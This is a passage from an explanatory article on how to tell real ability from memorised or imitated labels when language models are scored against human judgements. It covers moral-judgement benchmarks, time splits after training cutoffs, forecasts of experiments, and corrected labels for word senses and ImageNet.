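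Even GPT-4o-mini's ratings reflected some changes. When copying a classmate's answer sheet became copying a classmate's notes, its rating rose by 1.43 points and people's by only 0.97. The participants may also have missed some changes. They rated helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection 1.76 on average, clearly on the ethical side. Perhaps they imagined a harmless reason, or perhaps the familiar sentence about helping someone across misled them too. If it did, the new labels contain a weaker form of the same error.

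The models are also old. GPT-3.5-Turbo dates from 2023 and the others from 2024 or 2025, so the results are little guide to what the models of late 2026 would do. Some newer work is more favourable. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reports that models identify and weigh moral considerations at least as well as human experts. It also warns that an ambiguous or incomplete marking scheme can produce score differences unrelated to ability. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports that models identify much the same moral features in a case after irrelevant material is added.

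That second result concerns edits that shouldn't change a judgement, so it can't show whether newer models still have the fault that Schröder and colleagues found.

### High correlation with different ratings

The crude program's 0.99 on the originals also shows that sorting the acts into good and bad is enough for a near-perfect correlation. This is because no original had an average human rating between −1.96 and 2.40.

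GPT-4o-mini did little more than sort the acts into good and bad. Its ratings correlate with people's average ratings at about 0.56 among the 14 bad acts and about −0.09 among the 16 good ones. These figures are uncertain because each group is small and its ratings lie close together, but they don't support the idea that the model's ratings track which good acts people admire most. The model's ratings also differed from people's by an average of about 0.9 points, and were more extreme for 29 of the 30 originals. Dillion and colleagues' full set may include more acts of moderate seriousness, which would make their correlation of 0.95 harder to reach by sorting alone.

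Matthew Grizzard led a larger comparison of this kind, with 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations, 940 human raters and two models: GPT-4o and the version of GPT-3.5 that Dillion and colleagues had used. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the models' ratings again correlated highly with people's but differed from them by a meaningful amount in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did and bad acts as worse, differences that a correlation does not show.

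The models also gave the same rating to situations that people rated very differently. Across the 60 situations, one model used only 9 distinct values and the other used 16, while people's average ratings had 57. Part of this difference comes from averaging. One person filling in the survey would also have used few distinct values, but the mean of hundreds of whole-number ratings is usually a fraction and rarely the same for two situations.

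How closely a model must match human moral ratings depends on its use. Sorting acts correctly into good and bad is enough to tell a user that whipping a pony is wrong. A psychologist who wants to replace participants with a model needs it to reproduce their actual ratings, because experiments often depend on a difference of half a point between two bad acts. Reporting the correlation separately for good and bad acts, along with the average gap between model and human ratings, would show which of these uses a model is fit for.

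### How r/AmItheAsshole reaches a verdict

Survey scenarios are usually one sentence long. For longer stories, many researchers use r/AmItheAsshole, which has over 22 million subscribers. A user describes a conflict they were involved in and asks for a judgement. Other users reply with one of five codes and explain their opinion.

| Code | Stands for | Who is to blame |
|---|---|---|
| NTA | Not the Asshole | The other party |
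| YTA | You're the Asshole | The person who posted |
| ESH | Everyone Sucks Here | Both sides |
| NAH | No Assholes Here | Nobody |
| INFO | Not Enough Info | The user can't yet say |

A benchmark maker still has to turn the comments into a label. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* that earlier researchers usually used either the verdict of the most upvoted comment or the majority opinion. The two can differ. If 60 of 100 comments condemn the storyteller but the most upvoted one is a witty acquittal, the story is "wrong" under the majority rule and "not wrong" under the top-comment rule.

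Most of the forum's verdicts find the poster not at fault (NTA). In 684,360 comments from the second half of 2024, Russo and colleagues found that NTA and YTA together made up 98.6% of verdicts. They also report separate shares of 63% for NTA and 27% for YTA, which don't add up to that total, but NTA is the majority on either figure. If only those two codes count, a program that always answered NTA would match about 70% of the comments.

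The labels are also a poor measure of who was in the wrong, because the users hear only one side. And the users are people who choose to judge strangers online, whose standards may differ from the wider public's.

Russo and colleagues say that language models have trained extensively on Reddit, including this forum. A model could therefore agree with the verdicts because it remembers the thread, can predict how the forum would rule, or can judge conduct. The researchers who edited the forum's stories mainly wanted to know whether models can judge conduct.

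### Stories that still look like forum posts

Russo and colleagues wanted stories that a model would not associate with the forum. They began with 22,451 posts from July to December 2024 and had GPT-4o-mini retell each one as an ordinary dilemma, keeping the main events but dropping the forum's vocabulary and structure. They then asked GPT-4o-mini three times whether each retold story seemed to come from r/AmItheAsshole, and kept only the 7.2% for which it never answered yes.

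This is good evidence that a model can still link stories to a forum after the forum's vocabulary is removed. It is weaker evidence that the model recognised particular threads. A quarrel over who pays for a brother's degree is typical of the forum, so anyone who knows the forum might guess the source. The question also included the forum's name, and one "yes" in three was enough to exclude a story. Interpreting the 7.2% would require knowing how often GPT-4o-mini outputs "yes" for similar quarrels from advice columns or private letters.

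The filter also leaves the labels unchanged, as the verdicts of the forum's users. A model that has learned how those users judge could therefore match the labels on the 1,618 remaining stories without identifying where the stories came from.

For these stories, Russo and colleagues compared the whole spread of opinion instead of a single verdict. If 32 people had judged a story, they asked a model for its verdict 32 times and calculated

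gap = | share of people who found the conduct acceptable − share of the model's answers that did |

The gap averaged about 0.25 for the GPT models and 0.22 for a panel of ten models from several developers. It was small where people were nearly unanimous, but rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.3 for the panel where people split almost evenly. In these evenly split cases, even the best models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

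Some of this widening would occur even if a model always sided with the majority. If 55% of people acquit a storyteller and the model acquits every time, the gap is 0.45, compared with 0.05 if 95% of people acquit. The stories were spread almost evenly over levels of consensus from 50% to 100%, so such a model would have an average gap of about 0.25, the same as the GPT models. The measure therefore shows that models fail to reproduce disagreement, but not whether they judge the difficult cases badly.

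Russo and colleagues also narrowed the gap. They extracted the values people mentioned in their explanations, such as honesty or autonomy, and worked out how common each was for each topic. Before every verdict, they gave the model values randomly sampled in those proportions. The average gap fell from 22 percentage points to 8, and from 31 to 5 on the most divisive stories.

That is useful to anyone who wants a model to reflect the range of opinion on the forum, but it is weak evidence about moral judgement. The values came from the comments of the same people who supplied the labels. Drawing new values each time also makes a model's verdicts vary, and that variation alone brings them closer to the mixed verdicts of a divided crowd.

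### Taking the forum's language out

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured how much a model's verdict depends on the way a story is told. They collected 2,939 posts from January to March 2025, dates they chose to reduce overlap with training data. Gemini 2.5 Flash edited every post in eleven ways, and GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged the results. A verdict "flipped" if it differed from that model's most frequent verdict on the original post.

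| Version of the story | Example of the change | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Surface edit | A sentence about the weather | 7.5% |
| Persuasive addition | The storyteller says that friends disapproved | 10.8% |
| First person, without forum language | "AITA" becomes "Am I at fault" | 21.3% |
| Third person, without forum language | The storyteller becomes "the main person" | 27.3% |

On average, three runs of a model on the same unedited post failed to agree 8.3% of the time. The effect of surface edits therefore can't be distinguished from this noise. The two changes in narration together flipped 24.3% of verdicts, which is clearly more than noise would explain.

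One explanation is that a model that has read thousands of the forum's threads may recognise language such as "AITA" and answer as the forum would. The first-person version supports this. The original posts are normally in the first person already, so this version changed little except the forum's language and the closing question, but it still flipped 21.3% of verdicts. The direction of the flips also supports it, since both rewritten versions moved verdicts away from blaming one side and towards blaming everyone or nobody. ESH, NAH and INFO together make up only 1.4% of the forum verdicts that Russo and colleagues counted, so a model that had learned this convention would tend to pick a side when it could recognise the forum, and would do so less often when it couldn't.

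The other explanation is that the rewriting changed the story. An account of "the main person" and "their partner" sounds more detached than a confession, and a reader may infer different motives from it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that their rewrites can subtly alter who seems responsible, what people seem to have intended and how close they seem to one another, all of which can matter morally. Two reviewers checked 100 edited stories of all kinds. Both thought the central conflict survived in every story, but one found unintended changes in 19 stories and the other in 8.

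The question also changed between versions. For the original posts, the models were told the forum's name and had to judge whether the poster was "the asshole", using the forum's five codes. For the first-person version, they had to judge who was at fault, using plain labels such as "No one at fault". Someone who forgets to lock a friend's bicycle is at fault but probably not an asshole, so the two questions can have different answers.

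Changing the instructions alone can flip many verdicts. In a smaller experiment with unedited posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict flipped 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system message, a separate field for standing instructions, flipped 22.5%. These posts were chosen to represent four verdicts equally, including the unstable ones, so the rates are probably higher than they would be for all 2,939 posts. Still, the new instructions could account for a substantial part of the 24.3%.

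Researchers could separate the three explanations by varying one thing at a time. They would first change only the codes in the instructions, then remove only the forum's vocabulary from the story. They would also ask people who don't use the forum to judge both versions of the story. If those people changed their verdicts as often as the models did, the edit must have changed the story. If they rarely did, a learned cue would be much more likely. Researchers could also report how often a model's verdict on each version matches the forum's, because the flip rates compare a model only with itself.

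Across all the edits to the stories, verdicts that blamed the other party flipped 8.9% of the time, while verdicts that blamed nobody flipped 54.0% of the time. A benchmark made up mostly of stories in which the other party is clearly to blame would therefore make a model look stable.

A benchmark that forces a choice between codes may also reveal little about what a model tells a user who just describes a quarrel. In the smaller experiment, models blamed the storyteller in 38.2% of cases when the instructions asked for a verdict first. When they received only the story, they blamed the storyteller in 9.2% and often gave no verdict at all. The 9.2% is approximate because another model classified these free-form answers, and it agreed only moderately with human annotators.

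### Telling judgement from imitation

In *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) call the general difficulty the facsimile problem, meaning that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data.

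The philosopher Joshua May, a co-author of the paper, explained its argument to the university news site UAB Reporter (2026). The paper distinguishes moral performance (giving appropriate answers) from moral competence (giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate). Agreement with labels is evidence of performance. May and his co-authors think competence matters in practice because it is probably the best evidence that a model will keep performing well across many situations, for instance if hospitals used it to help allocate organs.

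One of the proposed tests uses new questions for which the familiar answer is wrong. *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* describes an example in which a man donates sperm to his son. The son would then be the child's father and half-brother. The case resembles incest, but the usual objections to incest don't apply, so a model that condemns it on those grounds has probably matched the pattern without considering the facts.

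Another test repeats a question in different words and formats. A third changes one detail at a time, with some details that matter morally and some that don't. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. Schröder and colleagues changed details that matter morally, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva made surface edits that don't. Their results can't be combined because they used different stories and models. Researchers would need to apply both kinds of edit to the same stories and test the same models on them.

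*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) takes up the proposal by questioning the model's argument. Each common type of argument has its own critical questions. For an argument from expert opinion, one such question is whether the expert knows the relevant field. The idea is that an imitation should break down when someone challenges its steps. A breakdown would be informative, but success is harder to interpret, because the web is full of people defending their moral opinions against objections and a model may have learned to imitate that as well.

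Tests of this kind were still uncommon in mid-2025. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models.

| What the papers did | Number of the 69 |
|---|---|
| Used a fixed set of cases | 66 |
| Compared the model's verdicts with a reference standard | 52 |
| Tested consistency across similar cases or repeated questions | 28 |
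| Tested how models weigh the morally relevant features of a case | 23 |
| Asked whether a verdict was reasonable, whatever the reference answer | 10 |
| Tested whether the model's stated reasons actually produced its verdict | 0 |

Snoswell and colleagues argue that reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral questions, so outside extreme cases there is no single correct label. Averaging or voting doesn't create one, since a group's combined verdicts can contradict one another even when each member is consistent. They would instead evaluate a model by whether its verdict falls within an acceptable range, whether it can give adequate reasons, whether it treats similar cases alike, and whether its mistakes are understandable.

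This would change how researchers score the forum's divided threads. If 55% of users judge that a poster was in the wrong and a model gives the opposite verdict, researchers usually count the model's answer as an error, but on this view it may be acceptable. It would also make scores depend less on the forum's majority, and so on the forum's habits.

Treating similar cases alike is not enough on its own. GPT-4o-mini gave almost the same rating to shaming the elder and to shaving him. A program that compared the wording would have classified the cases as similar and the model as consistent, so someone has to decide beforehand which cases differ morally.

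## New items: what testing after the training cutoff shows

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used forum posts from early 2025 to make it less likely that the models had trained on them. Researchers call this a time split, which means testing a model only on items written after its training cutoff. It is the simplest protection against recall, because a model cannot have memorised text that did not exist when it was trained. It protects much less against a model's use of source conventions, which usually carry over from older threads to new ones.

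### A new post on an old forum

Suppose a model's training data ends in June. In September, a woman asks the forum whether she was wrong to remind her brother about a loan just before his wedding. The regulars, who dislike people who mention money, say she was wrong, and the model outputs the same verdict. The model wasn't trained on this thread, but it was trained on thousands of older ones in which the same people condemned posters who mentioned money, and those are enough to predict the verdict. In the causal diagram, the time split removes the path through the individual page but not the path through the source's habits.

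Testing on posts written after the training cutoff does not fully rule out recall. A new post may be a semantic duplicate of something in the training data because it retells an old quarrel. A model that can search the web while it answers may also find the new post's thread.

If accuracy falls after the cutoff, the cause may be lost recall or harder posts. A second model with a later cutoff helps to separate the two. The figures here are invented:

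| | Posts from January to June | Posts from July to December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a June cutoff | 85% | 78% | −7 points |
| Model with a December cutoff | 86% | 84% | −2 points |

The second model could have trained on both sets of posts, so its 2-point fall suggests that the later ones are slightly harder. If the difference in difficulty is the same for both models, the other 5 points estimate how much a model gains from training data that covers the test period. That gain includes remembered verdicts and anything new about the forum's habits in those months. The comparison doesn't explain the remaining 78%, much of which a model could achieve by always acquitting.

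### Experiments that nobody had published

Social-science experiments suit a time split because researchers often have the results long before anyone else can read them. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) covers 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants and 476 treatment effects. A treatment effect is the change in people's average answer caused by, for example, reading a message. The researchers used GPT-4 to simulate Americans' answers in each condition, then compared the averages. If simulated readers of a message averaged 5.4 on a scale and simulated non-readers 5.0, the predicted effect would be 0.4.

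GPT-4's predictions correlated 0.85 with the real effects overall and 0.90 for unpublished studies. If GPT-4 had relied on results in its training data, it should have done worse on the unpublished studies, so this is good evidence against recall. It is weaker evidence that the training data contained nothing about those studies, because the researchers had preregistered their plans before running the experiments, and such plans are sometimes public before the results are.

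Many of the effects may also be easy to guess. GPT-4 matched or beat human forecasters, who hadn't seen the results either. Someone who expects every persuasive message to move opinion a little in the intended direction will probably get most of the signs right.

A correlation that pools effects from many experiments can also be high even if a model is bad at comparing the treatments within each one. Suppose two experiments each test three messages. The real effects are 1, 2 and 3 points in the first experiment and 11, 12 and 13 in the second. A model predicts 3, 2 and 1 for the first and 13, 12 and 11 for the second. It ranks the messages backwards both times, so a campaign that wants the best of three messages would do better to pick one at random than to use the model's top choice. Yet the correlation over all six effects is 146/154 ≈ 0.95, because the model correctly predicts larger effects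 in the second experiment.

*Nature* later published a revised version of the study, led by Ashwini Ashokkumar. It also reports results for a separate set of 15 megastudies, which are very large studies that usually compare many treatments on the same outcome. Correlations were lower for the megastudies, though similar to those of pooled expert forecasts. Lower correlations would be expected if part of the 0.85 came from differences between experiments, but megastudies also differ from ordinary survey experiments in other ways. The predictions also consistently overestimated effect sizes, an error that correlation doesn't measure.

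A test on a single study avoids the pooling problem. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) tested forecasts of 24 effects from a then unpublished experiment on how people react to men and women who express anger at work. GPT-4's forecasts correlated 0.89 with the results, and the combined forecasts of 119 human experts correlated 0.87. GPT-3.5's correlated only 0.07, so the effects were not obvious enough for any language model to guess. But both GPT-4 and the experts could draw on earlier psychological research on anger and gender. The result shows that a model can apply existing research to a new study of a familiar question.

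That is what researchers want for forecasting. Madden attributes such successes to interpolation from the enormous amount of text a model has already seen. To support a claim that a model understands how people form opinions, one would also want tests on unfamiliar designs, preferably with results that experts got wrong.

Training on older experiments can improve predictions for new ones. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) finetuned models on individual answers from past experiments, taken from a collection of 2.9 million responses across 210 studies. The finetuned models predicted answers better even in studies absent from the finetuning data. They may have learned something general about people, or how participants in online experiments typically use a seven-point scale. Either would help with a new study of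 the same type, so testing on new studies alone can't show which the models learned.

### Field experiments from 2024

*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) applied a time split to experiments outside the laboratory, on subjects such as job discrimination and household finance. Claude 3 Opus extracted the experiments' designs and conclusions from 276 papers published in leading economics journals between 2000 and 2024. The researchers discarded 377 conclusions that made no sense or did not appear in the paper, which left 1,261. For each one, Claude wrote a reversed version and an "unrelated" version, which typically said that there was no relationship. A GPT model then read the design and chose among the three versions.

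GPT-4o chose correctly 78% of the time when it reasoned step by step, compared with 33% for random guessing. Its stated training cutoff was October 2023, and its accuracy was higher on the papers from 2024 than on those from any other year. Chen, Hu and Lu conclude that memorisation is less of a concern.

Chen, Hu and Lu divided the papers by year of publication, but this is a weaker test than it looks because economists often circulate working papers for years before a journal publishes them. GPT-4o may well have trained on earlier versions of the 2024 papers. Accuracy for a single year is also noisy, because the collection averages only 11 papers a year. If accuracy varies between papers with a standard deviation of 25 points (a guess), the average for 11 papers has a standard error of 25/√11 ≈ 7.5 points, so a moderate drop in accuracy on papers the model can't recall could easily go unnoticed.

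The pattern of errors is better evidence against recall. Each model attempted every conclusion repeatedly, and the attempts were right almost every time for 71% of conclusions and wrong almost every time for 18%. Recall of the results would not explain so many consistent errors, but applying a general expectation would, because a model would be reliably wrong wherever the expectation failed.

Such expectations may explain much of the 78%. Journals publish fewer null results than positive ones, so a test-taker who always rules out "no relationship" could get close to 50% by guessing between the other two options. Assuming that job training, reminders and scholarships work as intended would raise the score further. A predictor given only the three options, without the study design, would be a better baseline than 33%.

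### How far to trust a stated cutoff

A time split also depends on the developer's stated cutoff date being right. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing on data published after the cutoff but points out that outsiders can't necessarily verify the date. Methods for detecting whether a model trained on a particular text can't confirm the date either, because they can miss texts that were in the training data.

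Even if a model's stated cutoff is correct for pretraining, later training may include newer text. The version of GPT-4o that Chen, Hu and Lu used is dated November 20, 2024, more than a year after its stated cutoff, which left time for such training. There is no published evidence that GPT-4o's later training included newer text. Conde, Grandury and colleagues say such training mainly changes how a model responds and can add only limited knowledge, which would reduce the risk but not remove it.

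The safest test therefore uses items written after the developer has published the model's weights, as Ludwig and colleagues recommend. A copy of the weights downloaded before the items were written cannot have been trained on them. For a model available only through a company's servers, researchers can plot accuracy by the month in which items appeared. A sharp fall several months after the stated cutoff would suggest that the training data runs later than the developer says.

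### Recognising a design and recalling a result

Where a time split isn't possible, researchers can test the model's knowledge by questioning it. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) reports such a test on simulations in which several language models play members of a society, for instance to study how opinions spread. Six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, received the instructions from 576 simulations and had to infer what each simulation was meant to study. They were right in 65.2% of cases overall, about 84% for strategic games, such as those about sharing public goods, and about 95% for bargaining games.

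The 65.2% recognition rate does not measure contamination, because a sociologist could often infer a paper's purpose from the instructions without having read it. One simulation of how fake news spreads, for example, told its agents to "demonstrate confirmation bias". An earlier pilot with older models found a recognition rate of 50.8%, but it covered only 39 papers, so the rise may reflect the choice of studies as well as better models.

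A model that recognises a classic design may give the textbook result even if the experiment is new and its wording has never appeared anywhere. *The PIMMUR Principles* cites two studies of similar behaviour in people. In a 1959 study, an effect appeared only among participants who could state the experimenter's hypothesis, and in a 1991 study, economics students were more likely than others to reach the outcome that theory predicts. If a simulated market settles at the textbook price, the model may have simulated buyers and sellers or recognised the textbook example. Writing the experiment after the training cutoff does not help determine which happened.

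Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, gave Claude Opus 4.7 the data from 180 published studies and had it write code to check one claim from each. Claude reached the original conclusion in 80% of the studies for which it produced a usable estimate. All the articles date from 2009 to 2018, before the model's training cutoff, so the results can't be split at the cutoff to test for recall.

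The researchers gave the model each paper's reference and claim without the data, and asked for the result. They measured effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. The model reported knowing 14 of the 180 papers. None of the effect sizes it recalled was within 0.05 of the published one, or even within the looser limit of 0.20.

That makes it unlikely that the model copied many of its answers from memory. But the model had instructions not to guess, so it may have answered "unknown" about papers it had partly learned. The sample of recalled papers is also small. Even if the model gave an effect size for all 14, a true success rate of 19% would produce no successes about one time in twenty. Holtdirk and colleagues add that having seen a study could help a model interpret the claim or choose a suitable analysis, even if it can't recall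 any numbers.

### Pleasant words and memorable sentences

Ratings of words and sentences are a hard case. Psychologists have collected average ratings, called norms, for thousands of words, and many are on the web. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (Conde, González and colleagues, 2025) compared eight language models with two public sets of norms. The Glasgow norms cover 5,553 words and properties such as valence (how pleasant a word is) and concreteness. The Lancaster norms cover 39,707 words and include how strongly people experience each one through taste, touch and other senses.

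The models generally agreed better with the Glasgow ratings, though both sets had been public for years, so publication alone doesn't guarantee agreement. Conde, González and colleagues suggest that the models do worse on the senses because they have no bodies. The wording of the question may partly explain the result, since it asked how much "you experience" a word by tasting, and a model could reasonably answer zero to everything. Gemma 2 rated "lemon" at 0.01 out of 5 for taste, though web text has plenty of information about how lemons taste. People rated it 4.45, and GPT-4o rated it 4.49.

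Good agreement is just as hard to interpret. Conde, Grandury and colleagues describe attempts to improve models' estimates of the age at which people learn a word. For Spanish, finetuning on 2,000 human ratings made the model's estimates correlate with human ratings as well as sets of human ratings correlate with each other, even for words outside the finetuning data. For English, finetuning on 2,000 ratings from a dataset published in 2012 helped little. The model may have been better at English to begin with, or it may already have trained on that dataset. Conde, Grandury and colleagues advise researchers to collect new ratings, because a model may do well on words in a published list and badly on others.

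Clark, Arriaga and colleagues (2026), in *To Words and Beyond*, tested predictions of properties that psychologists measure through behaviour. Their memorability data came from experiments in which people saw a series of words or sentences and had to notice repeats. "Does olive oil work for tanning?" scored 0.98 out of 1, and "We want to make it better" scored 0.56. They also used two sets of reading times, one from eye-tracking and one from people pressing a key to see each new word. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the human data that the predictions account for.

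| Property | Untuned models | Models finetuned on a quarter of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Memorability of words | About 0 | 0.53–0.59 |
| Memorability of sentences | About 0 | 0.45–0.49 |
| Reading time, eye-tracking | 0.27 | 0.08–0.57 |
| Reading time, key presses | 0.02–0.05 | 0.15–0.21 |

One explanation for the zeros is that the models had no published memorability scores to learn from. Memorability data is scarce because collecting it requires an experiment, and the GPT-4o mini version in the study dates from July 2024, before the word scores appeared in a journal in 2025 and the sentence scores in 2026. On this view, untuned models do well on valence because the web has many valence ratings.

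The other explanation is that people can't tell by reflection what they will remember. Their guesses about which sentences are memorable correlate only 0.24 with the measured scores, and for images the correlation is negative. In that case, text written by people would contain little usable information about memorability, however much of it a model read. By contrast, people can report how pleasant a word is, and they reveal it whenever they use the word.

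The eye-tracking result counts against the simplest form of both explanations. People can't tell by introspection how many milliseconds they spend on a word, and the eye-tracking data was also recent, yet untuned models predicted some of the variation in reading time. Clark and colleagues point out that reading time depends heavily on simple properties such as a word's length and frequency. A model can use these properties without having seen any reading times, whereas no similarly simple rule seems to exist for memorability.

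The finetuned models did much better on words and sentences they had not seen, and beat predictions based on features such as word frequency and distinctiveness of meaning. So they had learned either which properties make a sentence memorable or what this collection's memorable sentences have in common. The test items were new but came from the same source, so sentences from a second laboratory would be a better test.

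Researchers could also test the two explanations for the zeros. If an untuned model's answers correlate with people's guesses about memorability but not with the measured scores, the model has learned people's mistaken beliefs. The role of published ratings will be easier to test with later models, because the 2,500 sentences and their scores are now public. If a future untuned model predicts those scores well but fails on sentences measured after its cutoff, it has probably learned the published list.

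## New labels: corrections, fresh annotators and second sources

Testing a model on new items rules out recall, but the people who label those items may have the same habits as before. Researchers can instead keep the original items and replace the labels. This tests whether the model agrees with the old labels even where they are wrong, which new items from the same source can't show.

### How corrections separate two models

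Suppose 100 of the 1,000 labels in a public benchmark are wrong. One model has learned the public labels, including the labellers' usual mistakes, and another has the intended ability. Both match 810 of the 900 correct labels. The table shows their answers to the other 100 items and their total scores before and after experts correct the labels.

| | Repeats the wrong label | Gives the correct answer | Gives some other answer | Score, old labels | Score, corrected labels |
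|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that learned the labels | 80 | 15 | 5 | 89.0% | 82.5% |
| Model with the ability | 10 | 85 | 5 | 82.0% | 89.5% |

The corrections reverse the models' ranking. The test is fair only if the models didn't train on the corrections and the experts found the wrong labels without using the models' answers. The second condition is harder to meet because it means paying experts to check many labels that turn out to be right.

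### 211 corrected word meanings

In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) corrected a benchmark in which a model reads a sentence and chooses a word's meaning from a list in WordNet, a public dictionary database. For example, in a sentence about companies buying stakes in "auctioned fields", the old label for "fields" was enclosed farmland. Three professional dictionary writers changed it to an area with something valuable underground, such as oil.

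The researchers started with 4,917 items that another team had already corrected in 2022. Eight variants of GPT-5.5 answered every item, and the 363 items where at least six variants disagreed with the label went to the lexicographers. The lexicographers worked separately, and any meaning that at least two of them chose became the label. They changed 211 labels and confirmed 96. The researchers dropped the other 56 because the lexicographers couldn't agree on a meaning or because at least two found the item unanswerable.

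Philippov and colleagues then scored the same predictions on the remaining 4,861 items against three sets of labels. In the last column, a gain is an item a system got wrong under the 2022 label but right under the corrected one, and a loss is the opposite.

| System | Original labels | 2022 labels | 2026 labels | Gains and losses from the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% | 190 and 5 |
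| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% | 177 and 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 92.1% | 94.9% | – |
| ConSeC | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% | 113 and 79 |
| BEM | 76.6% | 79.3% | 79.7% | 95 and 79 |
| SANDWiCH | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% | – |

The last three are specialised systems trained on text that people had labelled with word meanings. SANDWiCH scores highest on the original labels and loses accuracy with each correction, somewhat like the model that learned the labels in the invented example.

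The leading language models may well have trained on the public labels. Philippov and colleagues argue that a model repeating those labels should have lost accuracy on the changed items, but GPT-5.5 gained 190 items and lost 5. The new labels did not exist when the models were trained. The researchers therefore attribute the agreement to "convergent competence", meaning the models and the lexicographers reached the same meanings independently, though they call this "evidence, not proof".

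### Errors that never reached the lexicographers

The way the researchers selected items almost guaranteed that GPT-5.5 would have few losses. The lexicographers could change a label only if at least six of the eight GPT-5.5 variants disagreed with it. If GPT-5.5 had learned a wrong label and kept repeating it, nobody would have reviewed the item, and the wrong answer would still count as correct.

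Suppose 400 of the old labels were wrong, and GPT-5.5 repeated 200 of those errors and gave the correct meaning for the other 200. Only the 200 it got right would go to review. The test would show 200 gains and no losses, although the model had copied half the errors.

The results are still good evidence that GPT-5.5 has some of the ability. It correctly answered 66.1% (about 203) of the 307 items that the lexicographers reviewed and kept. Of those correct answers, 190 were on items whose labels the lexicographers had changed, so it matched at most 13 of the 96 labels they confirmed. When it disagreed with the old label, the lexicographers chose its answer 190 times and the old label at least 83 times. The reviewed items had nearly eight possible meanings on average, so a model that departed from the old labels at random would have done much worse.

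Claude Fable 5 provides better evidence against copying because it came out after the selection and had no part in it. But if both models learned the same public labels, they probably repeat many of the same errors, and the items with those errors are missing from the test.

A random sample of the 4,554 unreviewed items would help settle this, and Philippov and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't collect one. If lexicographers checked 300 randomly chosen items and found no wrong labels, we could be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the unreviewed labels, or 46, were wrong. GPT-5.5's 190 gains would then far outnumber the errors it could have copied.

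In another experiment, which doesn't depend on the selected items, they had GPT-5.5 relabel SemCor, a collection of 226,036 labelled words, and retrained three older systems, changing only the training labels. GPT-5.5 disagreed with 21% of SemCor's labels, yet the retrained systems scored 2.4 to 3.4 points higher on the original test labels, which people had assigned years earlier. GPT-5.5 could have learned the habits of those test labels from the web and passed them on, but a preference for the first meaning WordNet lists, usually the most common, doesn't explain the gain. Accuracy rose by at least 11.7 points on items with some other meaning and fell slightly on the rest, the opposite of what that preference would produce.

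### Highlighted answers

The lexicographers did not see which meaning was the old label or which one a model had chosen. But the review website highlighted meanings that were plausible according to earlier annotators or the models. Model output could therefore influence the labels, which is criterion contamination in its original, narrow sense. The instructions warned that a highlight was not a hint, but nobody measured whether the warning worked.

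A model's suggestions strongly influenced annotators in a different task. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label the themes in excerpts from community conversations, some with suggestions from GPT-4 and some without. They scored GPT-4 by F1, which penalizes both missed and wrongly added labels and has a maximum of 1. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against labels from people who had seen no suggestions and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. When the website highlighted GPT-4's labels in advance, the share of them that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to 38%.

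Seeing a model's suggestions affects expert annotators too. *The LLM Effect* (2024) reports that experts' labels overlapped with a model's by 43.9% when the experts worked alone and by 71.5% when they saw its suggestions, a rise the paper attributes to anchoring.

The effect on the lexicographers was probably smaller. When the old label and the models disagreed, the website highlighted both meanings, so the highlights didn't favour the models over the old label. But they could have steered lexicographers away from a third meaning. A lexicographer who rejected the old label would then have been more likely to choose the meaning GPT-5.5 preferred. Lexicographers could review some of the items again without highlights to measure how often this happened.

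### What models learned from ImageNet's labels

Researchers in computer vision had tried new labels several years earlier. Each photograph in ImageNet has one of 1,000 labels. Its makers searched the web for pictures of, for example, a desktop computer, and asked people whether each picture contained one. A picture of a desk with a computer, monitor and keyboard could get any of those labels, depending on which search had found it. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) contrasts this method with asking people to choose among several labels.

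Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, collected new labels for the 50,000 test images and allowed several per image. Each extra point of accuracy on the old labels corresponded to 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half, so roughly half of the later progress on the old labels didn't show up on the new ones.

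Beyer and colleagues then looked at images with more than one correct label. A model that recognised every object but picked one at random would match the old label on 29.9% of the "desktop computer" images, while two of the best models matched it on 71.1%. They conclude that these models had learned which of several correct labels ImageNet tends to use. The models could learn this because ImageNet's makers had labelled the training images in the same way. Some of the advantage may simply come from choosing the most prominent object, since a person who did that would probably beat a random choice too.

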